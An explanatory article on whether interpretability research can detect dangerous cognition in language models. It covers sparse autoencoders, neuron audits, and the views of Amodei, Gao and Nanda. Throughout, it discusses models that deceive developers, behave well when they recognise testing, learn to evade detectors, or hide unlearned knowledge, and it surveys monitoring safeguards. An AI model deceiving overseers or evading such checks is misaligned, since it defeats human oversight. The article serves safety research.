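# Interpretability's Measurable Progress and the Question of Whether It Captures Dangerous Cognition

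## What interpretability measures and what it would need to cover

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. It is needed because developers mostly do not know the methods their models use. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until a large language model predicts text well, and nobody writes the rules by which the model answers a question. Mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field at issue here, tries to recover those methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from many of the field's main groups, lists monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour as the first of its goals.

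Dangerous cognition means internal computation that would lead to serious harm, such as planning to deceive the model's developers. A model with such a plan might give good answers throughout testing, so a test of its answers could miss the plan. Looking inside the model could reveal it, because the computation behind the plan has to take place somewhere in the network.

Interpretability researchers can measure their progress, and the results have improved. It is much harder to determine whether those results are relevant to dangerous cognition.

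### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) studied the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in March 2024. One of the prompts was the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". A person would reason that Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, that Los Angeles is in California, and that the capital of California is Sacramento. The prompt mentions neither the Lakers nor California. If the model takes the same steps, they must show up in its activations.

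A neuron is a single unit of the network and contributes one number to the activations. Most neurons that researchers have examined respond to several unrelated things rather than to one concept, such as California. This property is known as polysemanticity.

The favoured explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept or function. On this account, the California feature is a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons that each take part in many other features. The features interfere only slightly because only a few concepts matter at any one point in a text, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Superposition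 is still a hypothesis, and some researchers doubt that it describes everything a model represents.

If features share neurons, somebody has to unmix them, and the standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a far longer list of feature strengths *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction *d* for each feature, multiplied by that feature's strength, plus a constant *b*:

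*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Training jointly reduces the squared distance between the original *x* and the rebuilt *x̂* and a penalty on the total strength of the active features. The penalty pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. Training doesn't specify what any feature should mean, so a researcher or another language model later reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label for it. The label "California" is therefore a guess that needs to be tested.

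The guesses held up rather well for the Bryant prompt. Templeton and colleagues switched off the active features one at a time and measured how much each removal weakened the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", the most likely wrong answer. The five features with the largest effects were labeled Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt instead asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team (the answer is Boston), the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as one would hope. However, the California feature was only the 97th most active on the original prompt, so a researcher who looked only at the most active features would have missed it. The team also describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, because on some other prompts the same procedure found features related to the input or the output but no interesting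 steps in between.

### Circuits and probes

A list of active features does not show how the model got from Bryant to California. To find that out, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of features and the influences between them.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely copied method for finding them. It relies on the transcoder, a relative of the SAE. While an SAE reconstructs its own input, a transcoder takes the input to one of the model's processing blocks and predicts the block's output, also using a small number of active features, so it imitates a step of computation. Researchers replace the original blocks with transcoders to get a replacement model, a partly approximated copy that is easier to read. From this they draw an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others and the output for one prompt. The raw graphs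 are too large to read, so the team prunes them. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. The method doesn't replace the model's attention mechanism, which moves information from one token to another, so the graphs show what attention moved but not why.

Ideally, the graph for the Bryant prompt would show arrows from Bryant to the Lakers, then to California and then to Sacramento. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint overview of circuit research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, describe almost exactly that pattern for a similar question. They gave a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, the words "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas became active, followed by features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained shortcuts that ran straight from Dallas to Austin,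 so the chain of reasoning a person would expect was only part of what happened.

To build a probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, collects activations from texts that have it and texts that lack it, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. A probe for California would take an afternoon to build and wouldn't require an SAE. Probes are easy to train and often accurate, but each one detects only a property that someone thought to look for. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

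### What the yardsticks count

Five kinds of measurement come up again and again in this literature. The examples in the table come from Templeton and colleagues.

| Yardstick | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Separate directions that the SAE has available | Up to 34 million |
| Reconstruction error | How far the rebuilt activations lie from the originals, often given as a share of variance explained | At least 65% of variance explained |
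| Sparsity | How many features are active at once | Fewer than 300 per token |
| Explanation score | How well a feature's label fits the text on which the feature is active | Strong activations of four chosen features matched their labels closely |
| Intervention effect | How the output changes when a researcher turns a feature up or down | With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge |

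These are useful measurements, and each needs some care in the reading. About 65% of the features in the 34-million SAE never became active on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million live ones. Nor does every additional feature open new territory. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest of the three SAEs became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, all of them finer divisions of the same subject. (The larger SAEs also had earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest, so some of the growth was real discovery.)

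An SAE can reconstruct an activation more accurately if it uses more features, but that makes it less sparse. Researchers therefore track a training loss that combines reconstruction error and sparsity. Templeton and colleagues found that this loss falls fairly smoothly as they use more computing power, provided they divide it well between adding features and training longer. Laboratories can therefore improve this measure, within limits, by using more computing power.

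Explanation scores mostly measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity is the converse, whether the feature is active when the concept is present. The same team had more trouble measuring sensitivity, because it requires an unbiased supply of texts about the concept and because a feature may represent something narrower than its label suggests. This gap is awkward for safety work, because a deception feature that was right every time it fired could earn an excellent specificity score even if it missed half of all cases of deception.

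Intervention effects come closest to showing what a feature does. Forcing a feature to many times its natural maximum shows that the direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use. Switching off naturally active features, as in the Bryant example, is the better test of that.

### Coverage, and how a method can lack it

None of these numbers measures coverage, the share of safety-relevant computation that a method would reveal if it were present. Finding features with alarming labels does not establish coverage either. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength, but they warn against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying and from actually lying. A feature that responds to stories about betrayal may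 not be active when a model is itself misleading someone.

A method can lack coverage because nobody has found the feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, yet the 34-million-feature SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Rarity seems to be the main reason. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had their own feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The team estimates that an SAE would need something like a billion live features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The SAE's training text also matters. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts did. An SAE can still capture a concept that lacks its own feature, because several broader features can together pick it out (a large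 city, not a capital, in New York State), but a researcher scanning labels for the concept would not find it.

A different failure occurs when **part of the activation is unexplained**. An SAE that explains 65% of the variance leaves 35% outside every feature, labelled or not. Attribution graphs collect what the features fail to reconstruct in error nodes, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as containing "everything else". If the step from the Lakers to California fell into that remainder, the graph would show Bryant at one end, Sacramento at the other and an error node between them. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes are so common in many graphs that they prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

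Finally, **an explanation may not match the computation the model performs**, even when there are enough features and little error. The degree to which it matches is called faithfulness. The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of their test prompts. They had excluded the prompts on which the original was most confident, which made the test harder. To study a particular prompt, they add correction terms that make the replacement agree with the original exactly. They point out that agreement on the output does not guarantee agreement on the mechanism, and compare this to approximating a curve near one point, which becomes less accurate further away. To check the mechanism, they disturbed both models in the same way and found that the responses broadly agreed, with some deviations. Sharkey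 and colleagues complain that researchers in the field have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that faithful explanations are hard to tell from merely plausible ones. For example, a graph that runs from Bryant through California to Sacramento would look just as plausible if the model had simply memorised an association between Bryant and Sacramento.

These problems also need different remedies. A larger SAE will probably find more of the rare features and may shrink the unexplained remainder, but it won't by itself correct a wrong account of the mechanism.

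### Why coverage stays unknown as the numbers improve

Nobody can calculate what fraction of a language model's computation interpretability has covered, because nobody knows the total. Templeton and colleagues could report coverage of 60% of London boroughs because a complete list of boroughs exists outside the model. No such list exists for everything a language model computes, or for the ways it might try to deceive someone. The team say they have no gold standard for judging the quality of an SAE and use the training loss as a proxy.

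One way around this difficulty is to build artificial data whose true features are all known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made up 3,200 features, combined about 20 at a time into artificial activations with 100 dimensions, and trained four current types of SAE on them. In the more realistic version, where a few features are common and most are rare, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. This would be expected from a measure that averages over all the data, because a rarely active feature contributes hardly anything to the average.

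The same team then used a different check on real models, where there is no ground truth to compare against. They trained SAEs with an important part either fixed at random values or allowed to move only a limited distance from a random start, and compared these with ordinary SAEs on the standard tests. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the ordinary ones on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on how well individual features pick out known concepts, 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted editing of the model's answers, and 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance.

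The experiments cast doubt on whether a good score means an SAE has found most of the features, since an SAE can explain 71% of the variance and still find fewer than one feature in ten. They don't show that SAEs find nothing. The artificial features were random directions, which real ones may not be, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them when all were equally common. Some of the handicapped SAEs also kept a fair amount of freedom to learn. Larger SAEs do pick up rarer concepts, so an improving score is some evidence of improving coverage, though it doesn't indicate how much remains to be found.

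The problem also matters for automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Some proposals would give AI systems tasks whose outputs people can check, and lower reconstruction error is among the easiest research results to check. Critics fear that the systems would make real, verified progress on the tractable part of the problem, and that developers would mistake it for progress on safety as a whole and deploy models that they should not. Sharkey and colleagues raise a related concern about current human research. Concentrating on toy models, or on how larger models carry out selected subtasks, risks rewarding methods that do not carry over to the settings that matter for safety.

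## The view that measured progress leads to reliable detection

Optimists about interpretability expect its methods to cover more of a model as measured results improve, until developers can reliably tell whether the model tends to deceive them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for this view in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem in a state-of-the-art model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again to check whether the adjustment worked.

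### Amodei's forecast, and why he trusts internal evidence

Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei's own forecast was slower, and he would "bet strongly" on a reliable MRI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so by his estimates the MRI could come years after the models that most need it. He therefore urged other companies to put more resources into interpretability, and argued that export controls on chips to China could give researchers an extra year or two. He thought the earlier work would still be useful if the MRI came late, since each advance lets developers diagnose somewhat more.

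The forecast rests mainly on how quickly the field had moved. A year earlier, Amodei wrote, nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it, and by April 2025 researchers could do both. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean that about 3% had been found at best. Researchers had also traced only a small number of the millions of circuits he expected to exist. He granted that a complete list of concepts and circuits would have no practical value until somebody worked out how to use it to diagnose problems. As early evidence that this is possible, he cited an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

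A fast start is some reason for optimism, but it's weak evidence about the finish, because SAEs find the common features first.

Amodei's argument for looking inside a model is stronger, and it doesn't depend on his dates. He compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might tell you something, but nobody would rely on it. During training, developers reward a model for outputs that look good, which may produce a model that only appears to share their aims. They don't normally reward it for innocent-looking activations, so training is less likely to have taught it to disguise them.

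For this reason, Amodei wants interpretability to work like a test set, the examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training so that they can measure the model's performance accurately afterwards. He thinks developers should be very hesitant to train a production model on the readings of their interpretability tools, because those readings would then stop being an independent check. He also thinks they should avoid consulting the tools too often while adjusting a training run, because each round of checking and adjusting leaks a little information about the test into the training.

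Internal evidence is harder to fake only as long as developers keep it out of training. That independence also does not increase how much of a model the tools can read. If they can read 3% of a model's concepts, an accurate reading of that 3% may reveal little about the rest.

### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, aims to understand completely how neural networks work. This is more demanding than building a scan that catches most problems, and he gives two reasons for trying.

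Behaviour alone may not settle whether a model is scheming. Gao compares outside tests to debugging a program by printing a few values, which yields only a few bits of information per run and may give the programmer a misleading picture. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs and often exposes wrong assumptions the programmer did not know they were making.

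His other reason is that future systems will probably look very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works have some idea of when it will stop working, but if they have only found that it seems to work, it may fail without warning.

Gao also thinks that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, and he prefers much stricter tests than the usual ones. To test an explanation of a feature, a researcher replaces the feature's real activations with those predicted from the written explanation, and checks whether the model performs as well as before. An explanation that covers half of what the feature does should fail this test, even if it sounds right. To test a circuit, a researcher can use causal scrubbing, which swaps out activity that is irrelevant under the proposed explanation and again checks the model's performance.

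According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind that researchers can devise. He finds this partly encouraging, because the field is in no danger of running out of tests and can make progress by passing harder and harder ones. But a researcher who adopts a stricter test may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one, so Gao wants the field to value rigour more.

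As evidence of progress, he compares two circuits. The 2022 IOI paper explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, the units that make up the attention mechanism. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 channels, and it left out the model's other processing blocks. Gao's team at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team checks such a circuit by setting each component outside it to that component's average value over the whole training text, and the behaviour survives.

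Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models from scratch to be easier to interpret, while the IOI paper studied an existing model. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao hopes the approach could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small, early OpenAI model, and that studying it would teach researchers how to do the same for GPT-2.

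One commenter on Gao's essay replied that full understanding is unattainable because the world is very detailed and AI models absorb more of that detail than any human can hold. The commenter argued that a smaller goal, such as correctly answering any one question about a model, has the same problem, because a researcher can't be certain of the answer without ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that invalidates it. The commenter used to hope that researchers could get good answers without such certainty, but said this is difficult in practice because some models compensate when a researcher disables a part, and some contain attention heads that counteract the rest of the model's output.

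Another commenter defended the ambitious programme on grounds close to Amodei's. If developers optimise a model against a detector, the model may learn to hide from it. Developers who understand the cause of a problem can correct that cause directly, and would have less need to train against the detector. This seems right, but it is a reason to want full understanding and doesn't show that anyone can achieve it. Gao himself writes that full understanding may not be possible.

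### The cat-and-car neuron

Amodei and Gao both wrote when most of the field took superposition for granted. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata rejected that premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the view he now attacks. He co-wrote a well-known 2020 paper on circuits in image models and later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

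Cammarata's best example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. The neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that networks use single neurons to represent unrelated things. Cammarata re-examined the images that activate it, looking for a single thing they might have in common, and concluded that it detects a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car has a similar pointed outline from the right angle.

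People who look hard enough for a common feature will usually find one, so the proposal needs a test. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, unintentionally illustrates the danger in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of Cammarata's work. He imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated until one notices that Italy produces them all. But Italy produces many other things, and a neuron that did not respond to those would not be an Italy neuron. The V-shape proposal does better because it predicts that the neuron will respond to other pointed things, and the neuron does respond to fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables. Rounded shapes have the opposite effect, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell leave the neuron inactive.

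Cammarata calls the general process recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one pattern, then during training comes to detect others, each related to one it already detects. He describes a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the first and last of these would think they were unrelated. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to some strings of code and some Bengali text, and Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, they turned out to be "pr" words as well.

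Superposition and recursive generalization give opposite explanations for why two things share a neuron. Under superposition, the grouping is close to arbitrary, so researchers have to unmix the neuron before they can study it. If Cammarata is right, the network treats the things that share a neuron as related, and researchers can study the neuron without unmixing it.

Cammarata also offers an experiment on InceptionV1 that bears on this disagreement. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer. He blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look even worse. With ordinary architectural improvements that engineers have since introduced for other reasons, and no change to the model's size or training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. If a shortage of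 neurons had made the layer hard to interpret, it should have remained so in the improved model.

This is good evidence about InceptionV1 but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than an image classifier does. Amodei notes that researchers had expected superposition to be a much worse problem in language models.

Using neurons instead of SAEs matters a lot for coverage, because neurons are parts of the model itself and don't leave the unexplained remainder that SAEs do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running state. Summing these results over a layer's neurons gives exactly what those neurons contribute, with no error term. An analysis based on neurons can still go wrong, but the errors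 will be in the descriptions that people or AI systems write for the neurons. How good those descriptions are depends on what one accepts as a readable neuron.

### What the audits counted

The figures that drew the most attention to Cammarata's essay (1.7%, 70% and 90%) come from three audits that differ in almost every respect. The InceptionV1 result uses a different standard from all three.

| Audit | What it covered | What counted as readable | Result |
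|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation by GPT-4 captured over half the variance in the neuron's activity | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| InceptionV1 with an improved architecture, 2026 | The last layer | The neuron is easily interpretable | 99–100% |

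*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the criterion behind the 2023 figure and puts the count at 5,203 neurons. This demanding criterion required an explanation to account for how strongly the neuron fired across many pieces of text, including weak and unusual cases. The 2026 audits test whether a neuron has one main meaning, and they allow exceptions. For the "do it yourself" neuron, the explanation "the letters iy" would wrongly predict no activity on that phrase, so it might fail the 2023 test. The neuron passes under the newer standard, which treats the phrase as a related offshoot.

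The explainer changed as well. GPT-4 wrote the 2023 explanations, while Cammarata now works alongside much better AI tools. An improvement from this source is real progress, because researchers will have the better tools from now on. Unfortunately the published percentages don't show how much of the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better explanations and how much from a more lenient standard. (Sampling error is a minor issue by comparison. With 500 randomly chosen neurons it amounts to about four percentage points either way.)

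The Qwen3-32B audit also uses a different unit, the pole. A neuron in a modern language model can have positive or negative activations, and a pole is one of these two signs. Examining them separately makes sense because a negative activation subtracts what a positive one would add. But a neuron with unrelated jobs when positive and when negative would then count as two readable poles, while a count of neurons might record it as one unreadable neuron. Cammarata estimates that the remaining poles include about 7% that have two related jobs and 2–4% that are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, and thinks that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. The difference between 70% and 90% might reflect this or the change of unit.

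IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Some readers were far more enthusiastic, including an OpenAI employee who thought the work might come to be seen as a major moment in scientific history.

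### What later tests found

Cammarata labelled his essay a working hypothesis and promised a technical paper, which he co-wrote and which appeared on 10 November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. It groups what a neuron does into modes, according to the circuits in which the neuron takes part, and finds neurons with one mode, with mostly one, and with several. It then tests written descriptions of neurons in several ways, including simulation, which means using the description to predict how the neuron will fire, and coming up with new inputs that should activate the neuron. Tests like these are a clear improvement on asking whether a neuron seems to have one main job, because a vague description will tend to fail them.

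One example is a neuron that usually fires for Colorado but, in rare cases, fires for tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would be right nearly every time the neuron fired, but it would leave out the tornado cases. Such an omission hardly matters for most purposes. It matters more for dangerous cognition, which may well be rare and could go unnoticed in a neuron that everyone regards as understood.

The sparsity claim is that a model relies mostly on a few neurons to process any one token. To test it, Tigges and colleagues kept the most strongly active neurons in each layer, set the others to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, called experts. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They left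 one expert that is always active untouched.

That result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models also have many more neurons, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many for each token as the smallest. So a larger model may be easier to read neuron by neuron, yet require readers to keep track of many more neurons at once.

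A small rise in average error is also a weak guarantee of safety, because rare events barely affect the average, as with SAEs.

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, tested three older objections to neurons. Earlier researchers mostly described neurons by the texts that activate them, but Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. They found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it makes the same contribution in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure is encouraging, but it measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron that contributes one concept in one text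 and an unrelated concept in another would never contribute both at once.

Their other two findings also support Cammarata's view. They moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so researchers may not need a new dictionary for each layer. They also studied how models recall facts, and found that the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. The knowledge was therefore readable, even though it was spread across the network. This had been in doubt because it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

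### From readable neurons to a readable network

Though sympathetic, Ball points out that even if the audits hold up and nearly every neuron has an accurate description, Cammarata could still be wrong about what follows from those descriptions.

Cammarata supports the larger conclusion by arguing that each part of a network researchers understand makes the rest easier to understand. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where each solved piece restricts what its neighbours can be. If a researcher knows which neurons feed into an unknown one and which neurons it affects, most guesses about it will contradict something already known. A wrong description should also conflict with what researchers find in neighbouring neurons, which gives them a chance to correct it. AI agents could do much of the work, since there are far too many neurons for people to examine by hand.

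Cammarata suggests that it may be easier to understand the whole network than to understand only the parts that matter for safety. "Deception" is a human word, and a model's deceptive behaviour probably arises from smaller components that don't match the word very well. A researcher looking for a deception feature may find something that fits the label and miss the components that produce the behaviour. With a complete map, the researcher could start from the behaviour and trace it to those components. Cammarata also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls this last step of the argument highly speculative.

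Nanda's main objection applies to this last step. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects is harmless by itself, but combined with a neuron for socks it might form part of a plan to take over the world. Descriptions of individual neurons may not reveal what a combination of them means, just as a complete description of every transistor in a processor would not tell you which program it is running. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion possible pairs, not counting larger groups.

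Cammarata has a partial answer. He wants researchers to go beyond a list of descriptions by studying the connections between neurons and watching data flow through them. He has also come to think of neurons less as nouns and more as control flow, the part of a program that determines which instructions run next. On this view, a neuron often lets some information through and holds other information back, so its interactions are part of its description. Sparsity also helps, because researchers explaining what a model did on one token can ignore the combinations that were not active. That makes the problem much smaller than 47 billion pairs, although the results from inneratom-ai suggest that it grows again as models get larger.

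This answer seems adequate for explaining something the model has already done. It is less convincing for showing that a model contains no dangerous plan, because a researcher would have to consider combinations that have not yet occurred. The commenter who told Gao that one would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere made much the same point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, did not accept Cammarata's conclusions either, and replied with what IBTimes UK calls a pointed parable.

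Gao's substitution test would be a fair way to find out how much small errors in the neuron descriptions compound. Researchers could replace the activity of every neuron in a model with the activity its description predicts, and see whether the model still works. The model will fail if the errors compound, but it should keep most of its abilities if the descriptions together account for the network. Success would give researchers much better grounds for trusting the descriptions on questions about deception.

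*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some direct evidence on whether readable neurons help with safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful to auditors looking for hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a specially trained model with the same neuron in the original, and the neurons that had changed helped reveal what the training had put there. A developer can make the same comparison for a commercial model, but ordinary training changes many things at once, so the change that matters would be harder to pick out.

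Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and studying the neurons helped them see how. This is close to the case Amodei had in mind, in which a model's answers are misleading and researchers can correct the false impression by examining its internal activity. Shone and Dunlap had the advantage of knowing which facts to look for.

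## The view that interpretability is one imperfect safeguard among several

Nanda's doubts about neuron descriptions fit a broader position he set out in May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay. He argued that no current line of research, including interpretability, is likely to give developers a highly reliable way to check whether a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) is safe. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

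Nanda used to think that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and even that it was the only one. He originally wrote his essay against the stronger claim, but corrected the framing when he realised on a closer reading that Amodei had not explicitly made it.

### Why Nanda expects neither approach to be reliable enough

Nanda accepts Amodei's case against relying on behavioural tests alone, and notes that current models can already detect when someone is testing them. But he disagrees with the many people who conclude that developers must therefore rely on what happens inside the model. He calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", because it holds behavioural tests to a standard of high reliability that interpretability doesn't meet either. He defines high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though his argument doesn't depend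 on the exact figure.

Some of his reasons are familiar, such as missed features and the lack of a ground truth. He also points out that most of the best results come from toy models or outdated language models. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. Finding evidence of deception is also much easier than proving there is none.

He adds that models seem to contain some clean structure that researchers can understand, along with a huge number of special-case rules and half-learned habits that they can't. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but he isn't sure. If he is right, a method that reads only the clean part could still catch most deception, but if he is wrong, researchers could explain nearly everything a model usually does and still miss deception.

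Nanda calls his prediction a very strong statement and says he is not that confident in it. It concerns research that nobody has done yet, and a change in how developers train models could overturn it. He also feels unable to predict what would happen if vast numbers of AI systems worked on interpretability, perhaps inspecting every SAE feature in detail. He thinks this could well happen before superintelligence, so his pessimism applies mainly to research by humans.

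The argument shows that both approaches have deep flaws, but it doesn't show that they are equally deep. Amodei's reason for preferring internal evidence, that training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs, still stands. One reader of Nanda's essay made a related point about experiments in which researchers get a model to reveal a secret by questioning it. The reader argued that companies work much harder to make a commercial model sound friendly than researchers do with an experimental one, so questioning may work less well on the commercial model and its activations may be better evidence. Nanda agreed in principle that this pressure is a problem and said he was looking for behavioural methods that could work despite it.

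### How imperfect safeguards add up

The behavioural methods he has in mind go beyond asking a model whether it is deceptive. A second model can read the first one's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers can edit that reasoning so that the model continues as if it had already concluded that nobody is testing it. They can also question many copies of the model separately and look for inconsistencies, or set up a honeypot, a situation that tempts the model to reveal its goals.

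Probes take very little compute to run, because they use activations that the model computes anyway, so a developer can apply them to everything a model does and send suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate check. SAEs take more compute but could help auditors find problems they hadn't thought to look for. After an incident, researchers can use interpretability tools to come up with an explanation and then test it by other means, so nobody has to trust the tools completely.

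A second safeguard is more useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a behavioural check and a probe each miss 20% of deceptive acts. If their failures are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same acts, 20% still get through and the probe adds nothing. This is why Nanda thinks interpretability can be worth having even where it is less accurate than other methods.

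This view requires much less of interpretability than Amodei's MRI does, but the problem of coverage remains. To work out how much protection a set of safeguards gives, a developer has to know how often each one misses deception and how often they miss it together. Nobody knows either figure for the kinds of deception that no method has caught. The safeguards will also share some failures. If a model recognises a test and therefore behaves honestly, it will pass the behavioural check, and a probe for lying will find nothing because the model isn't lying.

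Nanda expected the combination to be most useful for powerful systems that fall short of superintelligence, since these should be easier to evaluate and control. Even for these systems, interpretability was probably not his first choice, and he thought monitoring the chain of thought offered easier gains. A researcher on AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely out of models that may work against their developers, mostly agreed but trusted the chain of thought less. Future models may reason in a form people can't read, and this researcher's group designed its methods assuming they would.

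### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Nanda's team applied a similar outlook to choosing research projects. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team had stopped aiming for an almost complete reverse-engineering of models. That work had progressed less than the team hoped, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth studying for its own sake, such as recognising when they were being tested.

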